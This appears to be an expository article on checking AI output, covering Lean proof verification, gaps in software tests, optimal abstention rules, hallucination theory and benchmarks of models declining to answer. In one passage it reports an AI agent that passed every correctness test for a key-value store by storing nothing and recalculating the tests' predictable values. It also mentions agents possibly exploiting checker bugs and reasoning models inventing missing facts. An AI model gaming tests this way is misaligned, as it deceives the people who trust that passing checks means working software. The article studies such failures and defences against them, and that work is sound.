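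Codes also rely on faults that do not depend on the code, but language models learn to write valid English whether or not it is true. For the same reason, a reader can miss a corrupted tool result that keeps its format. To catch a fluent false sentence, the reader has to compare it with a source outside the sentence.

### Where users can demand redundancy

A user can often ask for an answer in a form that gives a checker something to work with.

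| Output | What the check rejects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice with line items and a total | A total that differs from the sum of the items | An item left out of both, or two mistakes that cancel |
| Quotation with a page number | Words that aren't on the page | A quotation out of context, or a mistake in the source |
| Program with a test suite | Code that won't run or fails a test | Behavior that no test tries |
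| Formal proof | A step that breaks the rules of logic | A theorem that isn't the one the user meant |

The check has to come from outside the model. A model that writes both the items and the total could make an invoice balance by inventing an item. A model may also report that a quotation is accurate without having opened the source, so a program or a person should look up the quotation. In the ship case, asking for a quotation from the underlying intelligence would have given the analyst something to look up, although the analyst could still have misread it.

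Running code exposes many invented facts. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out that if an agent's program calls a software interface that doesn't exist, a realistic test catches the mistake at once. But they also report that attackers register the names of nonexistent packages that agents tend to call. The program then finds the attacker's package, and the mistake no longer raises an error.

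Tests also vary in quality. The SWE-bench benchmark uses tests to check models' fixes for real software problems. Even in a version with badly designed tasks removed by reviewers, 7.8% of the fixes counted as correct failed the developers' own tests.

### Proof checking in Lean

Formal proofs offer the strongest protection of the four. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Mathematicians' most popular software for this is Lean, in which they write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. A relatively small program called the kernel then checks every step.

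A proof written for people skips obvious steps, but Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that Lean requires every step. This used to make formal proofs extremely laborious. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents' reliability matters little to the result because Lean's kernel checks the proof, which serves as the witness.

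The classification of finite simple groups is a larger example. A group is a mathematical description of symmetry, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, and the classification lists them all. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced a complete Lean proof of 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

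The work exposed errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing assumptions, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that it had to resolve. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which helps to show that the list is complete. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, explains that the theorem's 1986 proof depended on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples, an error that had been in print for 40 years. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved the theorem by another route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

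Another project found similar problems in a proof of about a hundred pages from quantum computing theory. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) reports that the published theorem lacked two necessary conditions and that its proof had several errors in intermediate bounds. In both projects the main result held after repairs, so experts seem to have been better at recognizing true theorems than at checking every step of their proofs.

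The kernel is also a program, so it can have bugs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, Lean accepted an invalid "disproof" of a famous conjecture. An older version of an independent checker also accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after they received the bug report.

According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and a single command runs a proof through all of them. Anthropic's Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, under close human supervision, together with a proof that it is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof, so the argument is slightly circular, but a false theorem would now have to get past several programs. The same command also runs a fail-stop version of the official kernel, in which detected memory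 corruption causes a halt "instead of a silently wrong answer".

Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that mathematicians used con-leche in November 2026 to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Some people had worried that agents would exploit bugs in Lean instead of finding real proofs. Breitner had not seen any agent try this without being asked.

### When Lean checks a different theorem

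Lean checks that a proof establishes the theorem as written in code, which may not be the theorem its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which states that no natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This kind of mistake tends to get noticed, because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system.

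Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function on a non-empty compact set, such as an interval that includes both endpoints, has a maximum. The correct version states that there is some point *x* where the function's value is at least as high as at every point *y*. If the code reverses the order of "some *x*" and "every *y*", it states that for every *y* there is some *x* with a value at least as high, which is trivially true because *x* can be *y* itself. Lean will accept a short, valid proof of this statement, and a reader who sees only that the check passed may believe Lean has verified the maximum theorem.

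Some of Lean's conventions make such mistakes more likely. In Lean, 2/0 is 0 rather than an error, and so is 2 − 3 for natural numbers. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automated checks for hazards like these on about 10,000 statements from five benchmarks and their variants, and got 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases a machine could certify that something was wrong, for example because the theorem had a counterexample or because its assumptions contradicted each other, which makes any conclusion provable. The other warnings needed judgment, and many problems appeared in several variants, so these figures do not give an error rate.

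Long statements are hard even for experts to check. The classification theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof works. This is decent evidence against a definition that leaves out a group, because the list would then be incomplete and the theorem false. It is weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad, which would make the theorem easier to prove.

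Sometimes the code published with a paper was never meant to state the main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena found that about 38 of the 290 with Lean code neither stated nor proved their main result in Lean. OpenAI had not claimed that they did, but a reader could easily assume that the code proved the main result.

A written proof can also be wrong even when its theorem is true and has a valid Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a true statement about *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, with a proof that wrongly factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². They asked for the same argument in Lean. The chatbot used the right factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a proof that Lean accepted. The Lean code proved the statement but did not check the original written argument.

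Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version requires five and is therefore weaker. The researchers do not claim the paper is wrong. Lean has verified the theorem, but readers who want to rely on the paper's intermediate results still have to check the written argument.

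Translating a proof into Lean can hide the errors a user needs to see. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean and checks each step. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. A common cause was that the student's mistake, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, prevented the code from compiling. The system then revised the step until it compiled, which corrected the mistake.

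One remedy is to make the statement easy to read. The code for *The Herzog–Schönheim Conjecture for Solvable Groups* (2026) includes a separate file with only the theorem and the definitions it needs beyond Lean's standard library, so a mathematician can audit the statement without reading the proof. Another is to automate the comparison. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents a tool that uses a language model to match the results in a paper with those in its Lean code. The tool classified about 92% of 98 items correctly, which makes it useful for finding suspicious cases but too unreliable to replace an expert reading the main theorem.

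### What people want, what they write down and what they test

Software has the same problem, usually without the precision of mathematics. Krentsel and colleagues, who include the computer scientist Ion Stoica, describe two gaps. The requirement gap separates what people want from the requirements they write down. The model gap separates the conditions that a test assumes from those in actual use. ("Model" here means a model of the environment, not a language model.)

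Their main example is a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. An AI agent had to make one faster. Its version handled about six times as many requests and passed every correctness test, but it didn't store the data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program kept only the number that generated the pattern and recalculated each value when it was requested.

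The written requirements did not say that the store had to keep whatever values its users supplied. Few people would think to write that down, and Krentsel and colleagues admit that they did not. The model gap was that real users' data do not follow the test's pattern. Random test values would have exposed this shortcut but left the written requirement incomplete, and with a better requirement the test values would still have been predictable. The agent was like someone who knows in advance which *r* Freivalds' check will use and can therefore make a wrong product pass.

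A formal proof would not close either gap. It can show that a program meets its written requirements under every condition in the assumed environment, which tests usually cannot do. But if the requirements omit storage, a program that stores nothing can satisfy them. Adding reviewers, such as a second model acting as a judge, may not help if they all work from the same incomplete requirements.

Both gaps can close when the task is small enough. An 8-bit adder takes two numbers from 0 to 255 and returns their sum, starting again from 0 after 255. One formula states the requirement, and a computer can test all 65,536 pairs of inputs. Even then, the test covers only the arithmetic, so the adder might still be too slow or fail when it gets hot. Most of what people ask of language models is harder to specify than an adder.

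For such tasks, Krentsel and colleagues recommend releasing software to a few users first and continuing to check it in use. For the key-value store, a monitor could compare each value the program returns with the value the user saved. The monitor would raise an alarm as soon as a user asked for something that the program had neither stored nor managed to recalculate.

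## Mathematical results on when a model should decline to answer

Proof checkers, test suites and monitors all need something to check an answer against. Many questions people ask a chatbot have no such check, but a system can still withhold an answer that is too likely to be wrong. Statisticians worked out the best rule for this long before language models existed.

### Chow's rule

*On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives the rule for when pattern recognition systems, such as machines that read printed characters, should decline to answer. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and *d* for declining. An answer with probability *p* of being right has an average penalty of 1 − *p*. This is no more than *d* when *p* is at least 1 − *d*, so the system should answer in those cases and decline otherwise.

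In the ship case, suppose a false report does as much harm as 50 hours of wasted work, and an analyst can read the underlying intelligence in one hour. Then *d* is 1/50, and the chatbot should identify the cargo only if it is at least 98% likely to be right. If the harm equals 1,000 hours, the threshold rises to 99.9%.

A stricter threshold means fewer errors but also fewer answers. Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions, with 95% confidence on 400 of them, 80% on 300, 60% on 200 and 30% on 100, and that these figures are accurate. The last column of the table gives the total penalty when *d* is 0.25.

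| Lowest confidence answered | Answer rate | Share of answers that are wrong | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 5.0% | 170 |
| 80% | 70% | 11.4% | 155 |
| 60% | 90% | 17.8% | 185 |
| 30% | 100% | 23.0% | 230 |

Chow's rule sets the threshold at 75%, so the model answers the first two groups, which does give the lowest loss. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) treats the values in the two middle columns as points on a curve. The best possible curve is the limit of what any system can achieve with the same training data, and choosing a threshold means choosing a point on the curve.

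People often find it hard to assign a penalty to declining. They may prefer to set a maximum error rate and get as many answers as possible, or to set a minimum answer rate and get as few errors as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) proved in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that both goals lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, with a single threshold on the risk of error. In the example, a user who accepts at most 12% errors and a user who wants at least 70% of questions answered would both choose the second row. A target between two rows requires some randomness. To answer exactly half the questions, the model would answer the first group and a random third of the second.

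Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how many questions the system declines at each threshold, without marking any answers. Moving from the second row to the first withholds 300 more answers, each with a 20% chance of being wrong, which removes about 60 errors. The calculation, like the rule itself, depends on the confidence figures being right.

### Calibration and the ability to single out errors

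A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its record, so that answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. This is less useful than it sounds. Suppose three models each get 700 of 1,000 questions right, and each should answer only when its confidence exceeds 75%:

- Model A reports 70% confidence on every question. It is perfectly calibrated, but it declines everything.
- Model B reports 95% on 600 questions and gets 570 of them right. It reports 32.5% on the other 400 and gets 130 right. It is also perfectly calibrated, and it answers 600 questions with an error rate of 5%.
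- Model C gives the same answers as B but reports 99% on the first group and 90% on the second. It is badly calibrated, so it answers everything and has an error rate of 30%.

An engineer who has marked some of Model C's answers can easily repair it by moving the threshold to 95%, and it will then do exactly as well as B. No threshold can help with A, because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. A lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. More generally, Franc and colleagues show that a score is good enough for the best rule if it merely ranks questions correctly by their risk of error.

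### Why pretraining produces guesses

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a base model should be expected to make errors even if everything in its training text is true.

Their proof compares writing true statements with recognizing them. Imagine a test that mixes true statements from the training distribution with an equal number of random, plausible false ones. Any language model can take the test if someone classifies a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff. The theorem states that

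error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − *V*/*E* − *δ*,

where *V* and *E* are the numbers of true and false statements. The term *δ* measures calibration in a weak sense. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the cutoff and the total that the same statements have in the training distribution.

A model can fail the test in two ways. It can give a false statement a probability above the cutoff, in which case it will write that statement fairly often. It can also give true statements a probability below the cutoff. If the model is calibrated, the statements below the cutoff have about the same total probability as in the training distribution. Few of them are true, since a birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates for every right one. Each true statement gets only a small share of the total, so most of it goes to false ones.

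Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues proved that the error rate is at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If 200 of 1,000 birthday mentions concern people who appear only once, about 20% of further mentions will probably concern people who have not appeared at all. A calibrated base model states birthdays for such people about as often as the text would, but it has to guess the dates.

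The full bound subtracts some error terms, which matter when there are few training examples. If 20% of facts appear once and the model is perfectly calibrated, the error rate must be at least about 8% with a million training examples and at least about 19% with a billion.

The theorem does not make errors inevitable for finished chatbots. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never be wrong, but it would predict text poorly. Later training can move a model toward this behavior, but the model then loses the calibration that pretraining produces.

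The theorem also leaves some errors unexplained, such as the references that language models have often invented. Authors list their publications in many places, so few references should appear only once. The published version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), suggests that neural networks may just be worse than databases at storing titles.

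The theorem does not cover false beliefs, because it assumes that the training text contains no errors. An earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala did not consider whether statements were true. According to *Innovation* (2026), a "fact" in that framework is anything that the source of the training documents could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia. The mathematics therefore describes gaps in a model's knowledge. If the training text repeats a falsehood a thousand times, the model has no such gap and no statistical basis for treating the falsehood as uncertain.

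### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Developers train base models further, partly to reduce false statements, and judge the results with benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this scoring, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while declining earns nothing. Whatever a model's confidence, some guess has a better expected score than declining. Kalai and colleagues, who call the proof trivial, examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025. Nine used this scoring, and the tenth gave "I don't know" at most partial credit.

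Their 2026 version compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The o4-mini model got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. So o4-mini had higher accuracy but made almost four times as many errors. When instructed always to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was apparently lower in the first comparison because it declined more often, not because it knew less.

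This shows that accuracy can rank models in the wrong order. Finding out how much of the guessing in current models comes from developers trying to improve their place in such rankings would require evidence about how companies train and select their models.

Adding a calibration score to a benchmark would not remove the incentive. Kalai and colleagues (2026) note that a model could answer every question wrongly, report 0% confidence each time and have no calibration error. Its users would still get only wrong answers, and some would ignore the warning.

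### The penalty that makes declining worthwhile

The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses *L*. A guess with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is above zero when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering score better than declining only when confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, the examiner sets *L*/(1 + *L*) equal to *t*, which gives *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

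With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with 60% confidence would expect 0.6 points from guessing under ordinary grading, but under the penalty it would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should decline. (The 2025 preprint gives this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.)

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Equivalent *d* in Chow's rule | Expected score of a guess at 60% confidence |
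|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.25 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.1 | −3.0 |

This is Chow's rule on a different scale, with *d* = 1 − *t*. Some school examinations have long used similar penalties, and Kalai and colleagues add the proposal to state the penalty in the question itself. An invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for an elevator, so no single penalty suits every use. The same model can do well at every threshold if the question states the penalty, but without that information, a model that declines often enough for one threshold will decline too often or too rarely for another. Kalai and colleagues concede that people seldom state a threshold when they ask a chatbot something.

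A penalty also gives a simple test of whether a model is worth consulting. The average score per question is the answer rate × (*a* − *t*)/(1 − *t*), where *a* is the share of the model's answers that are right. A model therefore beats one that declines everything exactly when *a* exceeds *t*. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) proposes publishing scores across a range of thresholds, which would show how harmful errors have to be before a user is better off without the model.

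In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, four leading models of early 2026 declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but they still failed this test at the higher thresholds. All four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so fewer than 75% of their answers were right at the first penalty and fewer than 90% at the second. Having each model answer twice and decline if its answers disagreed raised its score at every stated penalty but lowered its accuracy under ordinary grading.

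### Whether models apply a stated threshold

The penalty formula gives the best policy for a model that can estimate its chance of being right and act on the estimate. Later experiments suggest that many models don't act on it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering as the stated penalties rose, even when their own confidence implied that they should decline. Explicitly instructing them to use that confidence made almost no difference. But scores improved when the researchers applied the best threshold to the reported confidence themselves, so the confidence was useful even though the models weren't acting on it.

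Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with Kalai and colleagues' wording. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced the share by less than one percentage point, although a higher threshold should have increased it.

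Moon also used a check that doesn't require knowing a model's real confidence. If that confidence stays fixed, a model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 should also decline it at 0.9. Without the added line, one model broke this kind of rule on up to 40% of the questions. In another test, Moon supplied the probability that an answer was right, so the models only had to compare it with the threshold. They still scored 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

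These models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment, whose behavior at least shifted in the right direction. Still, a high refusal rate is poor evidence that a model is weighing risks. An engineer can avoid the problem by having an ordinary program make the decision instead of the model. The program compares the model's confidence with the threshold and withholds the answer if the confidence is too low.

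### Guarantees from marked questions

That program needs a threshold, and the model's confidence may be badly calibrated. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a method that lets a user choose an acceptable error rate for a network that someone has already trained. In outline, an engineer using this approach:

1. collects questions with known answers that played no part in training the model;
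2. runs the model on them and records its confidence and whether each answer is right;
3. counts, for a candidate threshold, the answers above it and the errors among them;
4. calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be, given those counts;
5. picks the lowest threshold for which this upper limit is acceptable.

The fourth step is simplest when there are no errors. Suppose 300 answers pass the threshold and all are right. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, and it would be even lower at a higher error rate. The engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. In general, (1 − 3/*n*)^*n* is close to 5%, so the upper limit after zero errors in *n* accepted answers is about 3/*n*. A single error raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% for 300 answers.

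Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 accepted answers without a mistake. If the model answers only a tenth of the questions, someone has to prepare 30,000. Testing several thresholds on the same questions makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so each has to meet a stricter standard. With ten thresholds, a simple correction raises the error bound from 3/*n* to about 5.3/*n*. The answer key's own error rate also has to be below the limit, since a 0.1% guarantee means little if 1% of the marks are wrong.

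Such a guarantee covers the average over all accepted answers. Suppose 5% of them concern drug doses, and the model gets 20% of those wrong but makes no other mistakes. Its overall error rate is 1%, as guaranteed, but a nurse who asks only about doses faces an error rate of 20%. The engineer can test each subject separately, but then needs a few hundred accepted answers for each one.

The calculation also assumes that future questions come from the same source as the marked ones. Moon set a threshold with questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia, and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. At *t* = 0.75, the threshold did worse than giving the models the option to answer "I abstain". A new version of the model can also invalidate a threshold, even if users ask the same questions.

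A system can meet any limit on errors by answering very few questions, so a published error rate for a model that may decline is hard to interpret without the share of questions it answers.

### How this differs from a fail-stop machine

El-Yaniv and Wiener also studied a strategy much closer to fail-stop comparison. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits its training examples and answers only when all of them agree. Suppose it must predict whether a metal will be solid or liquid at a given temperature, after seeing it solid at 600 degrees and liquid at 640. Every melting point between those temperatures fits the evidence, so the learner will answer for 500 or 700 degrees but decline for 620.

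This learner never makes an error as long as the truth is among its hypotheses and its examples are correct. With a finite number of hypotheses, the share of questions it declines shrinks in proportion to 1/*m* as the number of examples *m* grows. With infinitely many, there may be no useful guarantee. El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed a case with linear classifiers, which separate two kinds of points by a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. In that case, any learner that guarantees zero errors has to decline every question. For a language model, there is no comparable list of hypotheses that is sure to include the truth.

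Like the storage processors in Schneider's construction, a program that applies a threshold sits outside the component that may be wrong. But it compares a number from the model with a fixed number, so a fault in the model can corrupt both the answer and the evidence for withholding it. The marked questions provide an outside check on the model's past answers, but nothing outside the model checks the next one.

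The method therefore works best for gaps in knowledge, where a model may have little confidence in any particular answer. But if the training text repeatedly gave the wrong year for a treaty, and the model has 99% confidence in that year, a threshold of 98% lets the error through. The engineer could stop it only by raising the threshold above 99%, which would also withhold every right answer in which the model had 99% confidence or less.

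## Tests of whether models decline to answer

A rule for when to decline helps only if models follow it. To test whether they do, an examiner needs questions that a model should decline. Some tests use questions that have no good answer, and others use factual questions whose answers the model may not know.

### What the tests can show

Some tests use questions that have no good answer because nobody knows it, because the question leaves out a necessary detail, or because it assumes something false. Any model that gives a definite answer is wrong. A model could pass by declining everything, so a good test also includes answerable questions and counts how often the model wrongly declines them. These tests are a poor measure of whether a model can recognize gaps in its own knowledge, because a careful reader can usually find the flaw in the question itself.

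In tests that use factual questions, the examiner marks each reply as right, wrong or declined. These marks show how many wrong answers the model gave, but not how many of its refusals were false alarms that withheld a right answer. To estimate that, the examiner has to make the model guess. Kalai and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini with and without the option to decline, and their figures imply that roughly one refusal in eleven was a false alarm.

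### Questions with no good answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets, which together contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions as well as answerable ones. It sorted the reasons for declining into six kinds. The question about the dog is based on an example in the paper, and the other questions are illustrations.

| Reason to decline | Example |
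|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | What was the first joke anyone ever told? |
| False premise | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? |
| Answer may be out of date | Who is the world chess champion? |
| Matter of opinion | Is it better to live in a city or a village? |
| Missing context | My dog needs 5 mg of prednisone per kg. What dose should she get? |
| Unclear intent | How far is it to Springfield? |

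For mathematics and science, the researchers took problems from existing benchmarks and deleted everything before the final question. A problem about a shopkeeper's apples might be reduced to "How many are left?" They also kept the original problems, so a model had to answer the full version and decline the shortened one.

A reply counted as declining if it expressed doubt, pointed out the flaw or answered only part of the question. A small language model classified the replies, and its labels matched human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between the tested models mean little.

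The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions that a model declined. Any definite answer to these questions is wrong, so this share is also the model's detection rate. It ranged from nearly 100% on one set of questions about unknown things to nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Models rarely declined questions they should have answered.

Average detection rates barely changed with size across the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. More accurate models declined more of the unanswerable questions among the shortened math problems, but fewer among the questions about recent events. The recent-events test is arguably harsh, because it treats a question as unanswerable if the answer changed after the model's training data ended. The model has no direct way to find that out and can only warn that its answer may be out of date.

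### The effect of training for reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and so makes similar ones more likely. They reward the model for correct answers to problems that a program can check.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models' detection rates were 24% lower on average. The rates were lower even on math and science questions, where reasoning training is supposed to help. The models often invented the missing information and solved the resulting problem.

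Raising the reasoning limit of one of the reasoning models from 512 to 4,096 tokens made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its detection rate stayed level on one set of problems and fell on another. Results were mixed when the researchers varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1, the only commercial reasoning model in the study.

A third comparison used Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Training on example replies, and then on people's preferences between replies, raised the detection rate for most kinds of question, though not for those with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, lowered it. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward caused the drop. That would fit the mathematics of grading, since declining is never rewarded if every training problem has an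 answer.

Describing when to decline in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question) raised detection rates for both kinds of model without causing many more false alarms.

The commercial models in the study, GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are several generations old, so its figures are weak evidence about the models people use in late 2026. The result about training is more durable because it comes from comparing models that differ mainly in their training. It applies to any developer who rewards only right answers.

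### Doubts that don't reach the answer

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, found that when reasoning models answer unsolvable problems, they have often noticed the flaw. They gave five open reasoning models math problems made unsolvable, for example by deleting a key number. The models were instructed not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but they declined only 17% to 54% of the problems.

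The models failed in two ways. Sometimes a model made up the missing detail and gave a definite answer, which is a silent error. At other times it repeated the same reasoning until it reached its 10,000-token limit. That wastes computing time, but nobody will mistake it for an answer.

The researchers then interrupted the models partway through their reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. When interrupted, the models could correctly decline in more than half of the cases where they had gone around in circles, and in a notable share of the cases where they had invented an answer. The models could often explain the flaw as well, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers asked them why the question was unanswerable, which told them that it was.

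Liu and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it writes. By the end of the model's reasoning, the classifier could tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones more than 80% of the time for most of the models. The network therefore contained information about the flaw even when the final answer did not reflect it. However, the classifier may have relied partly on side effects of the editing, such as odd phrasing where a sentence had been removed.

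This suggested a remedy that doesn't require retraining the model. A monitor based on the classifier checks the activations, and when they indicate an unsolvable problem, the system encourages the model to decline. The table gives the results on one set of problems.

| Model | Unsolvable problems declined, before → after | Solvable problems right, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% → 61% | 62% → 61% |
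| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% → 74% | 70% → 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% → 74% | 70% → 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% → 75% | 61% → 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% → 78% | 67% → 65% |

The gains are large, with little drawback. An existing method that cuts the model's reasoning short also made models decline more often. With this method, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B declined to answer 56% of unsolvable problems, but its accuracy on solvable ones fell by seven percentage points.

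The monitor resembles a processor's error-detecting circuits more than most forms of abstention do, because whether it steps in no longer depends on what the model writes. But it still reads the model's activations, which may look the same for a false belief as for a true one.

### Factual questions: AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests what models can recall in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. It comes from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that compares AI models. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and marks each reply as right, wrong, partly right or declined.

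The firm publishes a "hallucination rate", or more simply a guessing rate, which is the share of wrong replies among all replies that were not right. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates for October 2026 of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a November rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

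The guessing rate can mislead because it leaves out the questions a model gets right. Suppose one model gets 90 questions out of 100 right, gets 5 wrong and declines 5, while another gets 50 right, gets 5 wrong and declines 45. They make the same number of errors, but the first has a guessing rate of 50% and the second only 10%. A model can also get a low rate by declining nearly everything. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about a billion parameters.

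A user therefore needs to know the accuracy too. Carbon got 58% of the questions right, and Argon got 48%. So for every 100 questions, Carbon didn't answer 42 correctly, and 11% of those, or about 4.6, were wrong answers. These are silent errors, assuming they came without a warning.

Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48, which is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones per 100 questions. If it gets *a* questions right and half of the rest wrong, then *a* − (100 − *a*)/2 = 48, so its accuracy is about 65%. GPT-6.2 Astra must be more accurate than Opus 5.5, because Artificial Analysis ranks it second in accuracy, behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

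| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | over 65 | up to 20 | up to 14 | up to 24% |

Argon's low guessing rate comes partly from declining more often, since it gives about ten fewer right answers than Carbon. It also makes about 2.5 fewer errors. Argon is therefore the better choice if one wrong answer does more harm than about four right answers do good, which corresponds to a confidence threshold above about 80% in the penalty formula.

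The choice between Carbon and Opus 5.5 is more lopsided, because Opus 5.5 gives about 7 more right answers but nearly 13 more wrong ones. Opus 5.5 is the better choice only for someone who would act on an answer with less than about a 37% chance of being right. That could make sense for brainstorming, or when an answer takes seconds to check, but not for looking up a drug dose.

Artificial Analysis' net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which hides differences in how often models answer wrongly. In September 2026, using the older questions, the firm's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon a net score of 42 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 43, but Argon gave about 7.5 wrong answers per 100 questions and GPT-6 Astra about 19.

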